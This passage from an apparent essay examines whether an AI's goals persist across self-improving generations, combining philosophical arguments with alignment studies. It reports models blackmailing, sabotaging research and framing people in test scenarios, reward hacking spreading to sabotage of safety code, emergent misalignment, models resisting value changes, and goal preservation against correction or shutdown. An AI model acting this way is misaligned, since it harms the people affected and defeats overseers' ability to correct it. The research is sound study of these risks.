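A more philosophical case for waiting rests on doubts about rapid progress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may reach roughly human level, but objects to growth assumptions such as those in one of Bostrom's models, where a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

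Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

- Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold.
- One slow component holds up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster.
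- Energy, money and the laws of physics run out. Some transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance, for example in chess ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding.

The last of these depends on the scale. Under the Elo formula, when a program's rating rises linearly, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Neither the rating nor the ratio is the true measure of intelligence, so the chess data can't show whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially.

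Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and one appeared the following year. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at the testing organisation METR timed skilled people on software tasks and checked which tasks AI models could complete half the time. The length of those tasks, measured by how long they took people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in about six years. This is far slower than reaching infinity in 18 months, and it happened while companies were investing large amounts of money and chips, so Thorstad could fairly say it fits the pattern he described with Moore's law.

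The point about ideas is his best one, but it isn't enough by itself to rule out an explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let *s* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many of them run on the same chips. Each doubling then takes

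2^(1/s − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *s* is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time and progress accelerates. If *s* is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence pointed to a value somewhat above 1, but with a lot of uncertainty, and a shortage of chips for experiments could still produce the bottleneck that Thorstad expects.

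Thorstad argues that if the danger is further off, safety proposals designed for today's technology may be irrelevant to whatever replaces it, just as safety tools for the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s would be little use for deep learning. He adds that future generations will know more and have more money, so perhaps we should leave the problem to them.

This argument is reasonable for a distant danger, but slow growth doesn't make a danger distant, because how fast machines improve after they reach human level is a separate question from when they reach it. They also don't have to be orders of magnitude smarter than us to cause trouble. A chess player rated 800 points below their opponent loses nearly every game, though nobody would say the opponent's mind is a thousand times better.

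Gradual progress also makes early research more relevant in one respect. If machines improve in small steps, the first dangerous ones will probably be much like the ones just before them, so what researchers learn from one generation should mostly apply to the next. If a single unexpected insight produces a superintelligence overnight, today's research is much less likely to apply to it, but nobody will have time to do the research later.

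## Why the goals of the first self-improving system might matter most

Machines' goals, like researchers' lessons, may carry over from one generation of machines to the next. If the first self-improving machine passes its goals to its successor, and each successor does the same, then whoever sets the first goals has some influence over everything that follows, including things nobody alive today could describe. This is the reasoning behind the advice to shape the initial conditions.

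### A docile machine and a small push

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* notes that discussions of the singularity rarely omit this passage, but its own quotation stops just before the condition about control. Good's 1965 paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but in 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

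Vinge quoted the proviso but thought Good hadn't pursued the most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, the machine Good described would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The proviso is also circular, because asking a machine how to control it helps only if you already have reason to trust its answer. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, accept that people could leave much of the work to early smarter-than-human systems. A capable automated engineer, for example, could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor. But they wouldn't hand any AI problem to a highly intelligent machine that had reasons to deceive its programmers, so people would have to make the first machine trustworthy before it could help with the rest.

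Vinge argued for early influence in the avalanche passage. Although he thought nobody could prevent the singularity, he said people would start it and so had the "freedom to establish initial conditions". He admitted that the right nudge may be unclear, and his essay doesn't settle on one. He had hoped that making people smarter with computers would be safer than building machines that think alone. But he worried that this would create a "rather sinister elite", since evolution has taught humans to see competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He was sure only that people should consider projects to make humans smarter, which might give them more options.

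An avalanche is a discouraging comparison for a planner, because a skier can start one but can't choose which trees it hits. She can choose its path only if the mountain has separate gullies and the side of the ridge she pushes determines which gully the snow goes down.

### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom expected a superintelligence with advanced technology to be able to make the world conform to its values, whatever they were. For each value that influential people might plausibly hold at the time, some state of the world contains as much as possible of what they value. He called these states attractors. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever you drop it. Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, the world will get onto one of a fairly small number of tracks,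 each leading to its own attractor, and stay on it.

This would make planning much easier, because you would only have to give the first system the right goals, not predict everything that happens afterward. The Mechanize founders compared the future to a stream with only one valley to flow into. Bostrom sees several possible outcomes, and the people who build the first superintelligence could determine which one occurs.

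He suggested that forecasters could start from the values of those people, since the machine would share them unless its makers erred badly. Many people who work on alignment now regard such an error as the main danger. He also admitted that the final state might be hard to work out even if you knew the value. For example, nobody knows which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

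The hypothesis could be false, though. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) lists three possibilities. Many different futures may be possible, with our choices deciding between them. Or minds may settle into the same basic state whatever we do. Or we may join a realm that other minds already occupy, and how we got there won't affect it. Goertzel, an AI researcher, had no idea how likely each was. He thought that in the second and third cases, the only question is whether to go ahead at all.

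He did think that moderate compassion might be an attractor for many kinds of mind. People in small tribes survive better when they keep one another alive, so kindness evolves. But he found it harder to see how it would evolve in a large society, where each person depends less on any one neighbour. A superintelligence might not depend on us at all, so his argument is weak evidence that it would be kind.

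You don't have to be certain that there are several tracks. Suppose the officials with the $200 million testing programme think it would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points if there are several tracks, and not at all if there is only one. If they give each possibility a 50% chance, the expected gain is 0.005 percentage points. At the $10 trillion stakes used earlier, that gain is worth $500 million, which is more than the programme costs, so they should still go ahead.

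### Why an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom said that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and that it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and adopt a worthier goal. The usual argument for this is that an agent has to judge any change to its goals by its current goals.

Stephen Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a robot that wants only to play chess. Someone offers to make it want to play checkers as well. Suppose it can play ten games a day and would divide them equally between chess and checkers after the change.

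| | Chess games a day | Score by its present goal | Score by the proposed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept the change | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The two futures are equally good by the proposed goal, but the robot doesn't have that goal yet. It refuses the change because the change would mean five fewer games a day, which is worse by its present goal. Bostrom later called this tendency goal-content integrity. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates his reason for it, that agents are more likely to act on their present goals in the future if they still have them.

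The same reasoning sometimes gives a system grounds to change its goals. Omohundro mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid losing all of them. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then make deals with it. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only paperclips and is ordered to care about ecosystems instead. It rewrites its goal because it works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing. In all these cases the system changes its goals because doing so serves the old ones, but afterwards it acts on the new ones.

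An action may also be useful to an agent without being worth taking in all circumstances. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that staying switched on would help with a wide range of goals, but finds that substantial further assumptions are needed to conclude that machines with such goals would be catastrophically hard to shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that agents may like to keep their options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to do so. The chess robot, too, might prefer to keep its present goal but give in if resisting a change was difficult.

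This objection is a good one when the question is whether a machine will resist people who try to change it. It is weaker when the machine designs its own successor, because nobody is then pushing for different goals, and a mild preference for its existing goals would be enough to determine what it tries to build.

### From one generation to the next

The first self-improving system may build a successor that differs from the one it intended. The philosopher David Chalmers took up this problem in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" to mean a machine of roughly human intelligence, "AI+" one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" one as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. People will probably build only the AI, or perhaps the AI and the AI+. If we want the AI++ to have good values, each machine along the way has to pass those values on to its successor.

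Chalmers suggested that we could try to make each system value creating successors that share its values. He saw two ways this could still fail. Another value might take priority, for instance if saving the world from some emergency meant building a powerful successor at once, without time to get its values right. Or a system might try its best to pass on its values and get a result it hadn't foreseen.

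He also thought that a machine's values could be wrong without being hostile. If a machine cared about scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we would have little reason to expect humans to survive in the long run. So a small omission can be as serious as a reversal, because a successor that inherits nine values out of ten may not help us much if the missing one is human life.

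Chalmers noted that the problem would be less serious if Kant was right that sufficiently rational beings arrive at the same morality, since later generations of AI systems could then correct earlier errors through better reasoning. If Hume was right that intelligence and values are independent, greater intelligence will not bring about that correction. The young Yudkowsky had relied entirely on something like Kant's view.

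Values could get lost between a system and its successor even though computers copy files almost perfectly, because a successor with a different design may not represent the world in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine whose goal is to make diamond, which its programmers defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the machine starts to model the world using quantum physics, somebody has to work out what in the new model counts as an atom. The definition could stay the same word for word and still end up referring to something else.

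Vinge thought that even a human who became immortal would have to keep growing or end up like a repeating tape loop. He asked what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with its original self once it had grown enough. His question is a fair challenge to the chess robot argument, which covers only changes that somebody proposes and the agent considers. Changes can also happen without a decision. For example, people who become rich often lose touch with their old friends, usually without choosing to.

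### Trusting a successor you can't predict

A machine that tries to preserve its values needs some reason to expect that a smarter successor will work towards the same goals, even though it can't predict everything the successor will do. We have much the same problem with the machine. AI theorists call this sort of reasoning about a smarter successor Vingean reflection.

People often decide whether to keep thinking without knowing what they will think. LessWrong's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, because then she wouldn't need the extra minute. But she expects to be thinking about how to win, and if she expected to be thinking about how to lose, she would move at once.

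In *Vingean Reflection*, a paper introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that theorists need formal models of agents that reason abstractly about their successors. Expected utility maximization, the standard model of rational choice, doesn't meet this need because it assumes an agent with unlimited time to calculate, who could work out what its successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use mathematical proofs. They thought real machines were unlikely to act on proofs alone, but saw no better formal model.

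The details are in an earlier paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014). The agent has a default action for every situation, such as doing nothing. A clever component, which the agent doesn't fully trust, suggests better actions. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, which the agent verifies, that the action is at least as good as the default.

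This looks very safe. Now suppose the agent considers building a successor that works in the same way, with a default at least as good as its own. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action for which it has found a valid proof.
2. If it takes the default, the result is acceptable.
3. If it takes another action, there is a proof that this action is at least as good as the default.
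4. Whatever has a proof is true, so the action really is at least as good.
5. So it is safe to build the successor, whatever it turns out to do.

The agent has predicted none of the successor's actions, as we wanted, but it can't justify line 4. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains why with Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove that a statement is true if the system can prove it, then the system can already prove the statement.

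To use line 4 in general, the agent would need that kind of trust for every statement its successor might prove. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove all those statements, including "0 = 1". In this model, it could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so its safety check would approve any action. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can't prove line 4 about a successor that uses the same logic, so it has to reject an obviously safe upgrade. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

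An agent that trusts its later self too much may never achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or leave itself unchanged and decide again later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so there's no need to press it now. Its later self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. It doesn't depend much on formal logic, only on a great deal of trust in one's later self.

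One way round the obstacle is to give the agent a stack of logics, each strong enough to show that the one below is trustworthy. An agent that starts at level seven can approve a successor at level six, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom and can't approve another. A better solution lets the levels go up forever, but it works only for certain statements. These include some that are useful for a safety check, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world".

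*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes some odd gaps that these solutions leave. In one, an agent has proved a theorem but runs out of memory, so it writes the theorem in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and concludes that it must have proved the theorem, but for the usual reason it can't conclude that the theorem is true.

More recent work has tried to avoid relying on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches theorems in which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One theorem covers an agent that chooses its entire plan of behaviour in a single calculation. It holds if the world rewards agents only for what they outwardly do, but such an agent has no later decisions to trust. A second theorem lets the agent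 make decisions one at a time, but relies on what the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that self-reference prevents an agent from fully checking its own modifications, and that the only solution is to restrict the agent, for example to a finite set of possible changes and a limited evaluation of each. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin would require a proof for every change a system makes to itself, and thinks progress in language models and software verification has made this more realistic.

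None of this shows that values will drift. The Löbian obstacle makes an agent too cautious, and an engineer could always override it. But an agent that accepts upgrades based on good evidence rather than proof takes a small risk each time, and these risks add up.

### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose each generation preserves the values of the one before with probability *q*, and that the generations are independent. The probability that all *n* of them succeed is

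q^n

| Chance that each generation preserves the values | All of 20 generations | All of 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

If each generation has a 99% chance of passing its values on to the next, the values have about a two in five chance of being lost over fifty generations. For them to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, each redesign would need a success rate of about 99.8%. This risk applies per redesign, whereas Tarsney's model uses a yearly rate. If machines redesigned themselves every week, fifty generations would take less than a year.

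Testing new designs before switching them on helps a great deal. Suppose that 1% of new designs have the wrong values and a test catches nine in ten of these, so that the designers can try again. The failure rate per generation falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of getting through fifty generations without a failure rises from 61% to 95%.

You could also have three separate systems check each new design and follow the majority. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting through fifty generations without such an error is about 98.5%. But three systems that learned from the same data might all approve the same bad design, in which case the second and third add nothing. Small errors can also build up if the systems compare each design only with the previous generation, so they should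 also compare it with the original.

Shared causes of failure can also improve the odds. Suppose every generation uses the same method of passing on values, and there is a 99% chance that the method works perfectly and a 1% chance that it always fails. Each generation still has a 99% success rate, but the chance of getting through all fifty is also 99%, instead of the 61% it would be if each generation's risk were independent. Most of the danger then comes at the first handover, when people may still be able to do something about it.

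The success rate may also change over time. If the first handover has a 5% chance of failure and each later one has half the risk of the last, the values have about a 90% chance of surviving forever. The risk could fall like this if smarter machines are better at passing on their values, but it could also rise, since their successors would be more complicated and harder to check.

Values may also drift gradually instead of being kept or lost. If each of fifty generations shifts them by one unit, they typically end up about seven units from where they started when the directions are random, and fifty units away when every shift is in the same direction. Competition could push the shifts in the same direction. If Vinge was right that strict safety rules put a machine at a disadvantage, each generation would face pressure to loosen those rules a little.

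### If the first goals are wrong

An agent that protects its goals from change will protect bad goals as carefully as good ones. This is the most serious objection to relying on goal persistence, because programmers rarely get anything complicated right on the first attempt.

Let *g* be the probability that the first system has good goals and *P* the probability that its goals persist. If they don't persist, let *c* be the probability that whatever replaces them is good. The chance of a good outcome is then

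P × g + (1 − P) × c

Persistence improves this chance only if *g* is greater than *c*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first goals are good, and a 50% chance that their replacements would be, perhaps because people would have learned from their mistakes. If *P* is 95%, the chance of a good outcome is about 22%. If *P* is 61%, it is about 32%, so making the first goals more persistent would be harmful. But if accident or competition replaces the goals, *c* could be close to zero, and then persistence helps.

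Whatever *c* is, raising *g* by one percentage point raises the chance of a good outcome by *P* points. So the objection doesn't weaken the case for getting the first goals right, but it is a reason not to make them permanent before anyone knows whether they are right.

Soares and Fallenstein distinguish the challenges of making a system that reliably pursues its goals, finding good goals to give it, and getting it to cooperate with its programmers as they fix their inevitable mistakes. This cooperation is usually called corrigibility. Demski and colleagues describe a corrigible system as one that has no incentive to interfere when a human modifies it, and that also wouldn't encourage the change or manipulate the human into making it.

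Corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, is attractive to people who don't know which values are best. But it has to survive the same fifty handovers from one system to the next as any other property. A machine that cares about anything else will also tend to treat correction as a setback to that goal, as in the chess robot example.

### Minds without one clear goal

Omohundro's argument is about agents that pursue a goal consistently, but real machines may be much less consistent. One reply is that an inconsistent agent could lose money through a series of trades, as in the example of the safety and health grants, so advanced machines would come to act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that this reply fails, but thinks the way it fails teaches us something about how to model advanced AI.

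*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents a theorem on the other side of the argument. As its title indicates, the theorem applies to agents that judge actions by their consequences and are already content with how they make decisions. An agent that is not yet content with how it makes decisions could still become many different kinds of agent.

People don't always protect their present goals. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes. Häggström allows that superintelligent agents would sometimes reflect on their final goals, although it's unclear how often. They would then act on their goals, whether or not they had revised them.

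Omohundro's answer, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), is that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals, because a system that likes both chess and checkers has to decide how to weigh them whenever it can play only one. He may be right, but then the first programmers need to think about how a system that starts out with conflicting goals will settle the conflicts. What follows depends on this, and they may not have specified it. The initial conditions would still matter, but they would be harder to set on purpose than a single line of code that specifies what to maximize.

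### Hanson's case for law

The argument so far assumes that one system gets far enough ahead to determine the future. Robin Hanson doubts this, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in 2008. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would then help them build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team looked like the most likely small group to improve its own tools until it took over the world, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks the team had the key ideas but lacked thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

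Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if an early winner can easily seize resources. It tends to be small if information leaks, if competitors share standards, and if they need one another's products. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry spread far more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaks.

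Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added another factor, how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. An AI that rewrites its own code would have a tighter feedback loop than a team that builds a better computer mouse and then must come up with the next idea using the same brains. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

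Hanson thinks we should worry less about each system's values if no single system will dominate. In *Prefer law to values*, he argues that if you had to retire to another country, you would want cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, and you wouldn't care much about how the locals answered a survey about their values. He would likewise tolerate robots with many different values as long as they shared a law with us. He hopes that even robots vastly more capable than people would respect our property, because the same law would keep the peace among them. We could then live comfortably on our savings in a much richer universe.

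One of Hanson's readers pointed out that it would be dangerous for humans to retire among robots that wanted only paperclips, unless the law could also stop anyone from gaining too much power. Robots could also keep a strict law among themselves without extending it to us. European settlers in America enforced contracts with one another while taking land from people who had lived there for thousands of years. Hanson's plan depends on robots endangering themselves if they break the law in dealing with humans, and that might stop being true once humans have nothing the robots need.

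*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that trade is a poor second best. You gain something from a world economy that sells you what you want, but you would gain far more from one whose main goal was to please you. That's true, but Hanson could answer that good laws may be easier to get than good values. People have centuries of experience writing laws for those who disagree with them, but none specifying the values of a superintelligence.

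Laws also depend on the values of those who enforce them, so the choice between laws and values isn't a sharp one. Suppose ten equally powerful systems each have an independent 90% chance of acceptable values. If a single bad one can cause disaster, the chance of avoiding it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If any six good ones can restrain the rest, the chance is about 99.8%. Good institutions could therefore reduce the risk far more than a modest improvement in each system's values. But if all ten learned their values in the same way from similar data, they might all turn out bad together, leaving none to enforce the law.

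## Whether values set in training last in real AI systems

The theory of goal preservation is about a machine that designs its own successor, and nobody has yet built one that does this without human help. But developers regularly train, test and replace AI models, so we can at least check whether the values they train in at one stage last into the next.

### Whether today's AI contains a seed

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, even though AI writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, as it now does, might look like the beginning of a self-improving seed AI. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute, and the lab's internal capabilities index was rising at the same steady rate as before.

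Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, was more enthusiastic at the end of November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so his claim conflicts less with the October report than it seems to. Engelbart's computer tools did something similar for his team in the 1960s. Progress could also stay steady despite a lot of help from AI, if that help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

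OpenAI's coding agents are in a similar position. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they speed up the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They still fail 75% of the complex coding tasks that involve inference (running a trained model). OpenAI describes humans as "still central to AI development".

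The closest thing to a self-improving system today is a company together with its models, and people in the company can change the values of each new model they train. This is safer than a chain in which each machine designs the next with nobody checking, where small risks of losing the values add up. But human intervention also makes it harder to tell whether values last. If a good trait appears in five models in a row, it may have lasted, or engineers may have trained it in again each time.

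### Training that carried over and training that didn't

Anthropic's own Claude 4 models were among those that resorted to blackmail in the fictional office scenario of 2025. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a fix. They concluded that the safety training hadn't covered this sort of situation, rather than that it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or that the behaviour had spilled over from training on other skills. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the scenario the model worked alone with tools such as email. Without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, including many stories in which AI behaves badly.

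A small test supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, the model misbehaved considerably more often. The safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves, and some of this did not carry over when it played another AI.

The researchers ran three tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when tempted, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then tried the obvious remedy, which was to train it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in a very similar dilemma. The table compares this with other kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

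| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

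Thousands of near-copies of the test made surprisingly little difference when they showed only the right behaviour. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped a great deal. But the advice data did as well as the largest set of these examples with about 28 times less text, even though in the advice conversations the person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

The researchers also ran a broader automated audit that none of this training resembled. Training on the advice improved the audit results, but training on near-copies of the test didn't. Anthropic had already seen the same problem in a released model. After training on scenarios like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of good values if developers trained the model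 on something close to the test.

Another method was to train on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation.

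To see whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, through reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better also finished better. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models less harmful, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would survive training that pushed the other way. The researchers don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards in training that encourages it.

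In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different sets of principles, then gave the models identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on first. This is the clearest example of an initial condition affecting a later outcome, and it is closer to what a planner needs than Vinge's avalanche because the documents determined how the same later training turned out.

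Seven months after the work on advice and documents, Anthropic's view of alignment training as a whole was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), a member of the team that studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues had found some kinds of training that carry over, but they used older models and a limited set of tests, so their results show that good generalization is possible but not that a developer can rely on it.

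### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Bad lessons can carry over too, sometimes much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The trained model then gave alarming answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

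The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code was the same, but writing it no longer suggested anything bad about the assistant. This fits the finding that Claude learned more from an AI's reasons than from its actions. In both cases, the model seems to have learned what sort of character would behave this way, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

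A company may not prevent this kind of misbehaviour just by avoiding bad examples like those Betley and colleagues chose on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) got a similar result with programming tasks from the company's real training. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Safety training based on chat made it behave well in chat, but it went on misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model kept cheating.

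The damage may be fairly easy to undo once somebody notices it. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. That helps a company that can inspect and retrain its models. It's less reassuring for someone who hopes that good values will last through many generations, because it takes only a few thousand examples to make a model's behaviour worse and a few hundred to reverse the change.

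### What models learn from writing about AI

If a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover, then what people write about AI could affect how AI behaves. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like behaviour appears to be a model's default, without developers having to instil it. Claude once promised Anthropic's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A model that can learn to act like an office worker from text can presumably also learn to act like a treacherous robot.

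In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by present standards. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most writing about AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

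The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, the model has to design its successor and choose between passing on the goals its developers specified and secretly making the successor loyal to the model's own values.

The added documents covered situations like those in the questions taken from articles, but not those in the questions taken from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before any further training.

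| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make these models worse, since removing it helped. But adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the good examples show an AI that considers doing harm and decides against it, whereas a model trained without any writing about AI gets no examples of such a decision.

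All four models then went through the same post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect survived, though the gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25 because the model trained on ordinary text improved. Planners should worry about later training weakening the effect of an early choice only when it does so by making the better model worse.

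Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the model that had read ordinary text. This may be because a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. However, when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, they could produce harmful effects that lasted.

Before post-training, documents had a larger effect when the models were trained on them late in pretraining, which counts against the view that the earliest influences are the strongest. After post-training, a model trained on good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time without the special instruction, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many examples throughout pretraining. So even if people have to set the initial conditions before superintelligence arrives,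 it may often be better to act late in that period.

There are good reasons to read these percentages cautiously. Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and a model can give the right answer about its successor without being able to build that successor. The post-training was also a mild test of whether values last. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, not about deception or seizing power, so they put little pressure on the behaviour that the questions measured. The researchers could afford only one run of each model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

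Other research does suggest that pretraining is hard to erase. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which models tended to revert to what they had learned in pretraining, a tendency that grew with model size and the amount of data. If that holds for the largest models, values added only at the end of training may be lost more easily than habits learned earlier. Models have also sometimes acted to keep their existing values during training, as *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* describes.

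### Fatalist writing as an initial condition

Someone who writes that AI will inevitably take over, and that nothing anyone does can affect the outcome, is adding to the text that future models will learn from. Their writing is therefore one small initial condition, which slightly weakens the fatalist claim.

A single gloomy essay is too small a share of the training data to corrupt a model. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of documents during the main part of pretraining. A 1,000-word essay is about 1,300 tokens, so it would take nearly four million essays to match that. Even the full 5 billion tokens of bad examples raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six percentage points on one group of questions and not at all on the other.

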